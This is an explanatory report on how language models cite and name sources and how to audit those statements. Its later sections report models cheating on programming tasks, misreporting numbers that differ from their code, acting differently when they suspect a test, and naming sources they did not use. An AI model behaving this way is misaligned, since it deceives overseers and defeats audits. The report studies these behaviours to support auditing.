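Removal tests can show that a model's statement about its sources is wrong, but not how the model produced that statement. In 2026, two teams looked inside models for this process. One studied the citations a model adds as it answers, and the other studied its reply when someone asks afterwards where the answer came from. Both teams copied parts of a model's calculations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching.

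### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite some of the values, such as one layer's output, with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
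4. Repeat with other layers and tokens.

A large shift means the overwritten values carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Overwriting values that carry only what the prompts share, such as their language, causes no shift.

Researchers often measure the preference with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Let D be the logit of one token minus the logit of another. If the "clean" run shows the behaviour of interest and the "corrupted" run doesn't, the normalized score of a patch is

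score = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after copying some clean values into the corrupted run. The score is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the behaviour. A score can fall below 0 or exceed 1.

Copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the behaviour needs the original values. Suppose a model cites a page only if two internal checks both succeed, and both fail in the corrupted run. Restoring one check there won't bring back the citation, because the other still fails, but breaking either one in the clean run stops the citation. If either check is enough on its own, breaking one in the clean run changes nothing.

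### Adding a citation while answering

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They told the model to add "[1]" after information from the supplied document, and to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if the document was irrelevant. In their example, they supply the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and ask for Uganda's capital. The matched prompt has the same question but an irrelevant document of the same length and structure.

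After the answer, the model can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the logit difference between these two tokens. They used only examples with the same sentence structure, in which the bracket was clearly more likely when the model was given the relevant document and the full stop was clearly more likely when it was given the irrelevant one.

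The process seems to begin with the name that the document and the question share. The model's first feed-forward network adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Patching the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question has the same words in both prompts. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that this hidden state marks the name as one that also appears in the document.

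Many components then contribute, especially in layers 10 to 20. Corrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. We would expect this pattern if several checks must all succeed. Later layers raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop. This measure can't always distinguish a component that promotes the citation from one that only makes the model less likely to end the sentence.

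If the model cited the document because it had used the document to construct the answer, van Dort and Heuss would expect the hidden state at the answer token, "Kampala", to be one of the main influences on the citation. They found that it was not. They did find effects there in the later layers, but some are unavoidable because the model calculates each new token from the hidden state at the previous one.

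Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can cite sources by shallow matching, in parallel with answering. This would help explain why Command-R+ sometimes cited unrelated documents after Wallat and colleagues pasted a few words of its answer into them. But a model that reads Uganda's capital from a document must also connect "Uganda" in the question with "Uganda" in the document, so the same matching could be the first step in answering. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answer, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how far the two processes overlap.

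Their prompts also can't show whether the model cites a document because it names Uganda or because it gives the capital, since the relevant document does both and the irrelevant one does neither. If the model just as readily cited a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, the case for shallow matching would be much stronger.

### Repairing citations

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether they had found the right components by strengthening or weakening the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of components needed for citing by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations. With only 13 cases, the true suppression rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%.

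They then tested the same components, without reselecting them, on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require information from several documents. A response counted as correctly cited only if it cited every required document and no others. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 raised the share of correctly cited responses from 0.1% (about 7) to 2.4% (about 160). Multiplying them by 1.3 raised the number of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations from 4 to 124. The strict scoring missed some near-successes, such as citations written as "from Document 1" instead of in brackets.

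The components therefore affect citing beyond the simple prompts where the researchers found them, but amplifying them is far from a reliable repair. It may work partly by making the model cite more in general, since on the full set of simple questions it increased citations of relevant documents and, slightly, of irrelevant ones. The researchers also counted a repair as successful if the model cited the relevant documents, whether or not it had used them.

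### The key-value cache

The second study concerns what a model stores while it answers. Each attention layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token the model processes. When the model processes a later token, the layer compares that token with the earlier keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then combines the earlier values according to those weights. Software saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

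The keys and values a model caches for a piece of text depend on what came before it as well as on its own words. For example, "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used this dependence to investigate how models name the source of an answer they have already given.

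They tested two OLMo and two Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question, with instructions to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew. The researchers then asked for the source of the answer, which the model could give as "context" (the document) or "knowledge". These are the expected responses when the question is about the capital of France:

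| Document | Answer | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations for the stated source:

- The model re-reads the document and checks whether it contains the answer.
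- The model judges whether the answer agrees with its own knowledge.
- The model reads a trace that it stored in the cache while answering.

To test the first, they let a model answer "Tokyo" from the false document. Before asking for the source, they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with the Ottawa sentence's. A model that re-read the document would no longer find "Tokyo" there. But none of the four models changed its stated source in any eligible run, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked. When a model had answered "Paris" with an irrelevant document, inserting the sentence about Paris never changed its stated source from "knowledge" to "context".

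They then paired runs that had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents and different stated sources. They copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. In every eligible run on all four models, the stated source changed to match the run they had copied from. Copying from a run with the same kind of source changed nothing.

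This result implies that the stated source depends on something the model stored while processing the question and answer. The document stayed the same, so re-reading it can't explain the result, and judging the answer against the model's knowledge can't fully explain it because the answer and the weights didn't change.

The results were nearly as strong with paragraphs from Wikipedia. After the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph, 98.4–100% of stated sources stayed the same, depending on the model and the edit. After they copied the question and answer cache, 97.2–100% of stated sources followed the copied cache.

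These percentages cover only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and source before any editing. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where only 81–82% did, mainly because the model refused to answer. This filter makes it easier to attribute a change to the edit, but the 100% therefore shows only what controls the stated source, not how often that source is right.

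### Whether the trace records use

Afendulev and colleagues point out that the trace may record that the document contained an answer, not that the model used it. The models already knew the facts in the test, so when the document was true, the answer could have come from the document or the model's own knowledge. The researchers expected "context" in these runs and excluded any that gave "knowledge". A trace that recorded only the presence of a relevant document could have produced the same results.

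The location of the trace doesn't settle whether it records that a document was available or that the model used it. For runs with identical questions and answers, copying only the question's cache changed 75–100% of stated sources in three of the four models, while copying only the answer's cache changed 0–3%. In those models, most of the trace was therefore in place before the model began its answer, which might suggest that it records availability. But a model chooses the first token of its answer while processing the token just before it, which the researchers count as part of the question, so the model may already have been using the document at that point.

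Some evidence suggests that models name the source they used, rather than just one that was available. The researchers gave the two smaller models the same false document twice, once with an instruction to follow it and once with an instruction to prefer their own knowledge. In 48.4% of cases for OLMo and 77.9% for Qwen, the models switched both their answer and their stated source as instructed, and also responded as expected to an irrelevant document. In these cases, the model could name its own knowledge as the source even though the document offered an answer, so the stated source didn't just reflect what was available. But the instructions and the answers also differed, and the stated source might have depended on those differences instead.

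In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues altered the cached values directly. They calculated the average difference between the values in runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, then added or subtracted it after the model had answered. At its natural size, this change flipped fewer than half of the stated sources in every condition, but at three times that size it flipped 98.9–100%. Random changes of the same size flipped at most 1.1%.

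Doubling the difference and applying it while the model was answering often changed the answer too. It switched answers from the document to the model's knowledge in 71% of cases for OLMo and 51% for Qwen, and from the model's knowledge to the document in 85% and 73%. The same part of the cache can therefore affect both which source the answer comes from and which source the model later names. We would expect this if the cache recorded which source the model used, but the change might also work by making the document seem more or less relevant.

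Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* that changing a model's behaviour in this way doesn't prove that the model normally works like that. Afendulev and colleagues address this problem for stated sources by exchanging only differences that occur naturally between runs. Copying just the components of the keys and values that lay along the average differences changed 97.9% of stated sources for OLMo and 100% for Qwen. Copying everything else changed 1.1% and 0%. The components along the average differences therefore account for nearly all of the effect in the runs they tested, but what they represent is still unclear.

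### Asking a model where its answer came from

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Van Dort and Heuss examined whether a model opens a bracket right after its answer, while Afendulev and colleagues examined its reply to a separate question. A model might add a citation by matching names and later name a source by reading a stored trace. Both teams found that the question carries information about the document, even when the question's wording stays the same. The information could be the same in both cases, but neither team tested the other's task.

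Van Dort and Heuss's results imply that an inline citation may show little more than that the page and the question mention the same thing. If a user asks afterwards which sources the model used, its reply could draw on more of what happened during the answer. But if the trace records only that a relevant document was available, the reply will be no better than the citation for telling a page the model used from one it didn't need.

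A user who wants to ask the model afterwards what it relied on should do so while the document is still in the conversation. This advice is an inference from how the cache works. The cached keys and values depend only on the model's weights and the text so far. If a chat service drops an old document to save space and reprocesses the rest, the new cache will be the same as if the model had never seen the document. Afendulev and colleagues avoided this by deleting the document's entries while keeping the original cache for the question and answer. For the same reason, the cache would be the same whether the model wrote "Paris" as its answer or someone else typed it, so it can't be used to tell who chose the word.

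A larger model also uses its cache when it reports on its own answers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to choose a topic, such as a food, and sometimes supplied the first few words of its answer, such as "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had written the beginning for it. For five types of question where the model usually detected the supplied words, it gave a probability of 56–99% that someone had. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis (or the equivalent topic). The probability fell below 1% for four types and to 16% for the fifth. It fell even when they made the replacement just before the model answered, so the model seems to compare its answer with the stored request when it is asked.

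However, a model's reports don't always reflect the information inside it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal calculations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Yet simple probes on two of the models detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara trained to report the changes did so almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues' models may have had a similar problem with sources, since their statements became much more accurate after training. But the researchers' tests can't show whether the models learned to report information they already had or to infer the source in some other way.

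### Testing larger models and longer answers

These experiments, like other tests of a model's internals, require access to its weights. Researchers would also need to repeat the search for each model, because the relevant signals can change with size. Dassen and colleagues studied reports that Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model, attention and the feed-forward networks tended to change the hidden state in similar directions when a citation was correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, whose reports averaged about 1,100 tokens, their most accurate detector showed the opposite pattern.

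A signal may not transfer between subjects either. Shih and colleagues changed how authoritative a false claim sounded, for example from "an unverified rumor" to "definitely", and looked for the internal differences that made a model more likely to follow the authoritative version. They then swapped these differences between prompts about materials. This closed 57% of the gap in the model's behaviour when they had found the differences using questions about materials, but only 9% when they had used questions about colours. A test of source statements would therefore need to cover the subjects people will use the model for.

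Long answers make matched runs harder to construct. Afendulev and colleagues used conversations of fewer than 300 tokens, and could copy the answer's cache only when both runs gave exactly the same answer. Two long reports will almost never match word for word. Researchers could insert the same finished report into both runs, but the model might never have written that report from one of the two sets of documents. They would also have to test each claim separately and let the model choose among several documents, not just between "context" and "knowledge".

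Models can also become worse at identifying a source when the question comes later. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could tell if a word had come from the user or from the model itself. When the question followed immediately, the models always recognized their own words. When it came after a series of words, and nobody had corrected their earlier mistakes, they recognized only 38% of their own words, compared with 76% of the user's. The models were relatively small or old, but the result is a reason to ask about claims from the beginning of a long report as well as the end.

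Most importantly, the test would need cases in which researchers know whether the model used the document. As with probes, they can know this only if the answer couldn't have come from the document or couldn't have come from the weights. For example, they could ask the model for the capital of France and give it a page about France that doesn't mention the capital, to see whether it names any page on the right subject. Researchers should also report the results of every run, including those where the model's first answer or stated source was unexpected.

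## How to design an audit of stated sources

An audit of stated sources samples an AI's answers and checks whether each cited source supports the statement it is cited for and whether the model relied on it. Citation research has a well-tried design for checking support, and AI researchers have developed the removal tests and internal methods for checking reliance. Combining the two in one audit is an inference from both literatures, as is the advice below, except where a named source gives it.

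### What carries over from citation research

Quotation-error studies pair one statement with one source and grade the pair, a method that suits AI answers just as well. An auditor should draw the pairs at random, because someone who picks citations that look odd will overestimate the error rate. The auditor should also state whether the rate is per citation, per statement or per answer, since these can differ greatly.

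Definitions need to be final before anyone sees the results. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated Wallat and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They pasted four words of the model's answer into another page and asked the question again. In one version, they chose a page the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that page somewhere in its new answer in 79–90% of cases, depending on the set of questions, but cited it for the sentence the words came from in only 11–20%. The higher figure doesn't measure post-rationalization, because the model had cited every one of those pages before the researchers pasted anything in. They had written down their main outcome before running the scoring program, so they couldn't pick the more dramatic number afterwards.

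The audit should also keep graded severity and two separate raters. The raters should not know which model wrote the answer or the results of the reliance tests. A rater who knows that the model never used a page might judge more harshly whether the page supports the claim.

### What does not carry over

Teplitskiy and colleagues treated scientists' own accounts of their influences as the truth because they had little other evidence. An auditor can't do this with a model, because the model's account is what the audit is testing. On user suggestions, the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored at most 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

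Unlike a scientist, who can't unread a paper, a model can answer the same question again without it. The auditor can repeat this test as many times as the budget allows.

The acceptable error rate should depend on what happens when someone acts on a bad citation. Human error rates are useful for comparison, but they shouldn't be used as the limit. About 17% of quotations in medical journals are wrong, and nobody chose that rate as tolerable. An AI's errors may also do more damage, since one model can repeat the same misreading in thousands of reports.

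### Recording the outcomes

Suppose a water company is considering a new lining for its old pipes. An AI research assistant reads a folder of 40 documents and writes a report with citations for the company's safety reviewer. An auditor then grades each citation for support (full, minor error or major error) and for reliance:

- Reliance is shown if the statement changes when the auditor removes or alters the source, or if a calibrated internal method traces the statement to it.
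- Reliance is not shown if the tests had a good chance of detecting it and found none.
- Reliance is undetermined if the tests conflict or could not have detected it.

This invented case fills every cell:

| | Reliance shown | Reliance not shown | Reliance undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full support** | "The lining lasted 14 months in a trial", citing the trial report. Without the report, the assistant can't give a figure. | "Chlorine kills most bacteria in water", citing a handbook. The assistant writes this with or without the handbook, and even when the auditor alters the handbook to deny it. | "The pipes date from 1962", citing a survey. A map gives the same date, and the answer changes only if the auditor removes both. |
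| **Minor error** | "The trial found no leaks", citing the trial report. The trial looked only for leaks at the joints. The claim disappears without the report. | "The lining softens at 130°C", citing a data sheet that gives 128°C. The assistant writes 130°C whatever figure the auditor puts in the sheet. | "Installation takes two days", citing a manual that gives two days for short pipes only. The assistant's figure varies from run to run, with or without the manual. |
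| **Major error** | "The lining passed its toxicity test", citing a laboratory's letter. The test is still under way, according to the letter. The claim disappears without it. | "Two nearby cities use the lining", citing a price list that mentions no cities. The assistant makes the same claim without the list. | "The lining meets the safety standard", citing a page about another product. The developer has withdrawn that version of the model, so nobody can rerun it. |

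One finding doesn't fit in the grid because it involves an email the report never mentions. The report recommends installing the lining in spring, but when the auditor removes an email from the manufacturer's sales manager, the assistant recommends waiting for the toxicity results instead. This may be the most important thing the reviewer learns, and checking the citations would not have revealed it.

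The reviewer can use the two kinds of grade together to decide what to do next. The toxicity claim came from a letter that the assistant misread, so the reviewer should read the letter and look for other mistakes the assistant made about it. The claim about nearby cities probably came from the model's weights, so rereading the price list won't help, and the reviewer should drop the claim unless someone finds independent evidence.

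The auditor should publish the undetermined cases. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19–24% of their cases as undetermined, and warn that their rates are biased if those cases differ from the others. Suppose an audit of 400 citations finds reliance for 240, finds none for 80 and leaves the other 80 undetermined. If the tests made no mistakes, the model did not rely on between 20% and 40% of its citations. Leaving out the undetermined cases would give a misleadingly exact 25%.

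Omissions need a separate denominator. For documents in the context, it is the number that influenced the answer, and the auditor can report what share of them the model failed to name. The auditor can't calculate this share for what the model learned in training, because there is no list of the training documents that influenced the answer.

### Sampling real answers and keeping records

The sample should come from real use, because rates vary with the setting. In their main test, Khan and Bhuyan pasted the four words into a page that the model had read but not cited for that claim. The model then cited that page for 9–15% of claims in three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for 2.9% in a set about other web pages. They advise against quoting a rate from one set as a property of the model. Rates also vary with the prompt, so an auditor who edits the company's prompt may be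 measuring a different system. When Abbas and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to four, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%.

Some questions will yield no usable answer, and the auditor should publish how many. Of the 499 questions in one of Khan and Bhuyan's sets, the model declined to answer 149 and broke the required citation format on 35, which left 315. If models decline the questions where citing is hardest, the remaining answers will make them look better than they are.

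Reruns are possible only if the company keeps full records, including the system prompt, every page the assistant opened, and the model's version and settings. Rasheed and colleagues go further and propose a standard for research agents, called Auditable Autonomous Research. Its four measures are, roughly, whether claims have links to evidence (provenance coverage), whether those links are sound (provenance soundness), whether the report reveals conflicting evidence (contradiction transparency) and how much work it takes to check (audit effort). The agent would store the links in a searchable database and check them while writing.

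Such a standard would make support much easier to audit. It would also cover conflicting evidence, which a check of individual citations misses. But if the model itself writes the link between a claim and a passage, that link is another stated source the auditor has to test. A log kept by ordinary software is better evidence. An auditor can use it to prove that a page never entered the context, though not that the model used a page that did.

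### Checking support

Two raters can grade a few hundred pairs by hand. For larger samples, the auditor will probably want a program to do most of the grading. The auditor should first test the program on errors planted in the company's own documents.

Abbas and colleagues checked citations with a program that judges whether one text implies another. After they put false values into the retrieved pages, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original value in 35 answers and cited a page each time. None of the cited pages still contained that value, so a working checker should have failed all 35 citations. Instead, the program gave them a higher average support score (0.33) than the citations in answers that followed the altered pages (0.21). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they have written. But these pages did not agree with the answers, so the simpler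 explanation is that the program fails to detect a contradiction in a single number.

*LatentAudit* (2026) describes a fuller set of planted errors. The researchers took 400 sound examples from each dataset and made four versions of each: one with the original evidence, one with evidence that contradicted it, one with evidence from the wrong source on a similar topic, and one with only part of the original evidence. An auditor could do the same with the water company's folder. Results from someone else's data are a weaker guide, a problem that *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) examines for automatic measures of support.

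### Testing reliance

The auditor can start with the cheapest test and stop when the answer is clear:

1. Look in the log. If the cited page was not in the context when the model wrote the claim, the model can't have taken the claim from it during that run.
2. Remove the cited page and ask again four times, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the original claim comes back at most once, the answer depended on the page.
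3. If the claim keeps coming back, search the context for other copies of the fact and remove those too.
4. If it still comes back, put a false value in every copy, including titles and captions, and see whether the model repeats it.
5. Remove all the uncited documents together. If the answer changes, at least one of them mattered and the report omitted it.
6. Apply an internal method to the cases that are still open.

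In the fifth step, the auditor can find the influential document by removing half of the uncited documents, then half of whichever half affected the answer, and so on. This works only if one document is responsible. If either of two documents is enough to produce the answer, removing one half may change nothing, and the auditor can record only that the answer depended on something in the uncited group.

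All of these tests need a control, because answers also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the source. Khan and Bhuyan measure the effect of the pasted words as

effect = P(model cites the page | words pasted in) − P(model cites the page | words not pasted in).

In one version, the researchers replaced an uncited page with an unrelated one before pasting in the words. Without the pasted words, four models cited the unrelated page in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the control made little difference, but the researchers had to run it to know that. For a removal test, a suitable control is to remove an irrelevant page of about the same length and count how often the claim disappears anyway.

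In a long report, it can be hard to find the same claim in a new version. Khan and Bhuyan look for the sentence that shares the most words with the original, and accept it if the shared words make up at least 30% of all the distinct words in the two sentences. That works for short factual answers. For the water company's report, a person would have to match the claims, or the auditor could turn each claim into a short question and ask the assistant that. The answers would be easier to score, but this tests whether the assistant needs the page to answer the question, and it may have used the page differently when it wrote the report.

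A method that examines the model's internals must draw on more than its confidence. Abbas and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the disputed number with the page in its context, and the model's uncertainty at that point. On five of the six models, neither measure was detectably better than guessing at identifying answers that came from memory. They did not test attention or hidden states, which may contain more information.

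### Calibrating on planted facts

Before trusting a reliance check, the auditor should try it on cases where the source of the answer is already known. The auditor can create such a case by adding a made-up fact to a single document, such as an invented serial number for the test rig in the trial report, and then asking the assistant for it. Neither the assistant's weights nor any other document can contain the number, so a correct answer must have come from the trial report.

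Each planted fact gives two test cases. The auditor pairs the answer with the trial report, which the check should pass, and then with another document in the folder, which the check should flag. Sensitivity is the share of wrong sources that the check flags, and specificity is the share of true sources that it passes. If the check flags 80 of 100 wrong sources and passes 90 of 100 true ones, its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9.

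The planted facts should resemble the real ones. A serial number is easy to trace because it looks like nothing else in the folder, so the auditor should also plant ordinary dates, opinions, and conclusions that can be drawn only by combining two passages. The auditor should put some of these in long documents and some in the system prompt, where the models trained by Zhou and colleagues did worst.

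The wrong sources in this calibration test don't contain the fact, but a post-rationalized citation usually leads to a page that does. The check will probably miss more of those citations, so 0.8 is likely too optimistic for the cases that matter most. Choosing different facts wouldn't fix this, and, as with probes, nobody can label those cases with certainty.

### When the statement and the test disagree

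Suppose the assistant cites the survey for the age of the pipes, but removing the survey changes nothing. The assistant may have named a source it didn't use. Or the test may be faulty, or another document may contain the same date. Each explanation calls for a different test:

| Explanation | Next test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant sources | Remove every copy of the fact, then ask with no documents at all | The answer survives without the survey but changes when all the copies are gone, or the model can answer from its weights |
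| Faulty instrument | Run the same check on planted facts of the same kind, and have people read the case without seeing the verdict | The check also fails on the planted facts, or the readers spot a mistake in the test |
| False statement | Delete the date from the survey, leave the map alone and ask again | The assistant still gives the date and still cites the survey |

The auditor should normally rule out redundancy and a faulty test before accusing the assistant of making a false statement. Even then, the last test in the table shows only that the assistant will cite the survey for something the survey doesn't contain. This makes the original citation doubtful but doesn't prove it false, because the assistant may have read the date in the survey the first time.

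To check for an omission, the auditor should test whether a source the report doesn't name affected its recommendation. If the sales manager's email seems to matter but isn't named, the auditor can change the month in the email from April to September and see whether the recommendation changes to match. The auditor should also ask the assistant again with a stricter question, in case it took "sources" to mean only published documents.

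Blinded readers are good at finding faults in the test. In an early round, people disagreed with Abbas and colleagues' automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements came from page titles the researchers had left unaltered. After the researchers corrected the titles, three new readers judged 120 cases, and their majority verdict matched the labels 83% of the time (kappa 0.66).

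However, people are less reliable as the final judges of whether a model relied on a source. In 18 of the 20 remaining disagreements, the readers thought the model had answered from memory when it had given the false value from the page. Usually the answer also included an objection that the page seemed wrong. The readers apparently assumed that a plainly false answer was the model's own mistake.

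An auditor can also be too quick to blame the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks, and at first thought some of the cheating flagged by the automatic grader was a grader bug, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Being able to check for such discrepancies is another reason to keep full records.

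### Correcting for an imperfect check

Suppose the check flags 60 of 400 citations as sources that the model didn't rely on, or 15%. Some of the flags are false alarms, and the check has missed some bad citations. If the true rate is r, the check should flag

flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for r gives

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

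With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, r is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05/0.7, or 7.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The standard error of the 15% is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the corrected rate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 12%.

The result is very sensitive to specificity, because most citations in this example are sound and even a small share of false alarms adds up. Keeping the other numbers the same:

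| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 12.5% |

If the specificity is really 0.85, false alarms alone would account for every flag. The last row shows what happens if the check misses many post-rationalized citations, as it probably does.

The correction gives a rate for the whole sample but doesn't identify the bad citations. At a true rate of 7.1%, about 29 of the 400 citations are bad. The check flags 23 of them, along with 37 good ones, so only 38% of its flags are right. Abbas and colleagues work out when such flags are worth showing to users. If missing a bad citation is c times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging helps only when the share of correct flags is above 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Their own detector never got above 45%, so by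 that standard its flags did more harm than good. At 38%, flagging helps only if missing a bad citation is at least 1.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely for a safety report, since a false alarm takes the reviewer only a few minutes of reading.

### Several citations from one answer

The calculation so far treats the 400 citations as independent. But citations from the same answer tend to be good or bad together, because the model wrote them from the same documents in the same run. If each answer contributes m citations and the correlation between them is ρ, then n citations are worth

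n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five citations per answer and a correlation of 0.2, 400 citations are worth 400/1.8, or about 222. The interval around the corrected rate then widens from 2–12% to about 0.4–14%.

Uncertainty in the calibration widens the interval further. If the auditor measured sensitivity and specificity on only 100 cases each, the interval is about 0–17%. With 1,000 cases each, it would be about 0–14%, so the calibration would add very little to its width. Planted facts are cheap to make, so there is little reason to save money on them in an expensive audit.

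The auditor can use the same effort better by checking one citation from each of 400 answers. The citations are then close to independent, as long as the answers don't share a folder of documents. A citation is less likely to be selected when its answer contains many, so the auditor should weight each one by the number of citations in its answer.

If answers contribute different numbers of citations, resampling is simpler than the formula. Khan and Bhuyan drew whole questions at random, with replacement, until they had a new sample as large as the original, and recalculated the rate. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In their comparisons of two models, which mostly had between 280 and 880 claims per model, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. An audit of 400 citations is therefore too small to show whether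 a new version of a company's assistant is two points better.

### Closed models and the cost of reruns

Outside auditors usually can't apply an internal method to a closed model. Even Abbas and colleagues' best signals require the model's probabilities with and without the page, which closed frontier models don't provide. Auditors can still remove and alter sources, because this requires only text. A developer could run an internal check on an auditor's behalf, but the auditor should supply the planted facts and not reveal which document contains each one, so that the developer isn't assessing itself.

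The number of reruns depends mainly on how the auditor looks for sources the AI used but didn't cite. In the 400-citation example, removing each cited page and asking four times takes 1,600 reruns. Suppose the 80 answers each had a folder of 40 documents and cited five. Testing the other 35 documents one at a time would take another 11,200 reruns, while removing them all together would take 320, plus a few more for each answer that changes. Reruns cost more with agents that search the web, and the results are harder to interpret, because an agent that searches again after a page is removed may find the same fact elsewhere. The auditor should replay the saved pages instead, or report that the test covers the agent's searching as well as its use of sources.

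Zhou and colleagues recommend reruns of this kind in high-stakes settings, even for models they have trained to name their sources. They worry that a user may read "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit may also go wrong if the model suspects it is being audited and behaves differently. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

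Judging by Anthropic's own figures, suspecting a test can change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

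In a small experiment, peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

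Neither result concerns citations, but a model that cheats less under observation might also name its sources more carefully. Sampling from real use helps, because the model wrote the original answers without any sign of an audit. The reruns are more likely to look like a test, since a folder may have a missing survey or an impossible date. An auditor could measure the effect by running some questions twice, once with a line saying that someone will check the sources. If the model's statements become more accurate with the line, its scores in an obvious test will overstate its accuracy in ordinary use. No change would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may have suspected a test both times.

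### Training on the audit's own score

Developers will be tempted to train models on whatever the audit measures, and Khan and Bhuyan recommend something close to this. They tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rewards for correct answers. None had become measurably better at resisting the pasted words, and one was three points worse on one of the four sets of questions. They conclude that developers have to reward faithful citation directly, and suggest penalizing a model whenever it cites a page because of pasted words. The test needs no judge model, so it takes little enough compute to run during training.

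The penalty might improve citations, but it would make the test an unreliable measure of them. A model could learn to ignore four stray words at the end of a page, where Khan and Bhuyan always put them, and still cite pages that merely agree with what it already knew. The penalty might also teach the wrong lesson. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered page does contain the answer's words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

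An auditor can guard against a model that has merely learned the developer's test by using a different kind of test. If the developer trained with pasted words or removals, the auditor can put false values in the documents. If the developer trained with false values, the auditor can use pasted words or removals. The auditor should also write new planted facts for each audit and never give them to the developer. If a model's score rises on the developer's test but not on the auditor's, the model has probably learned the developer's test.
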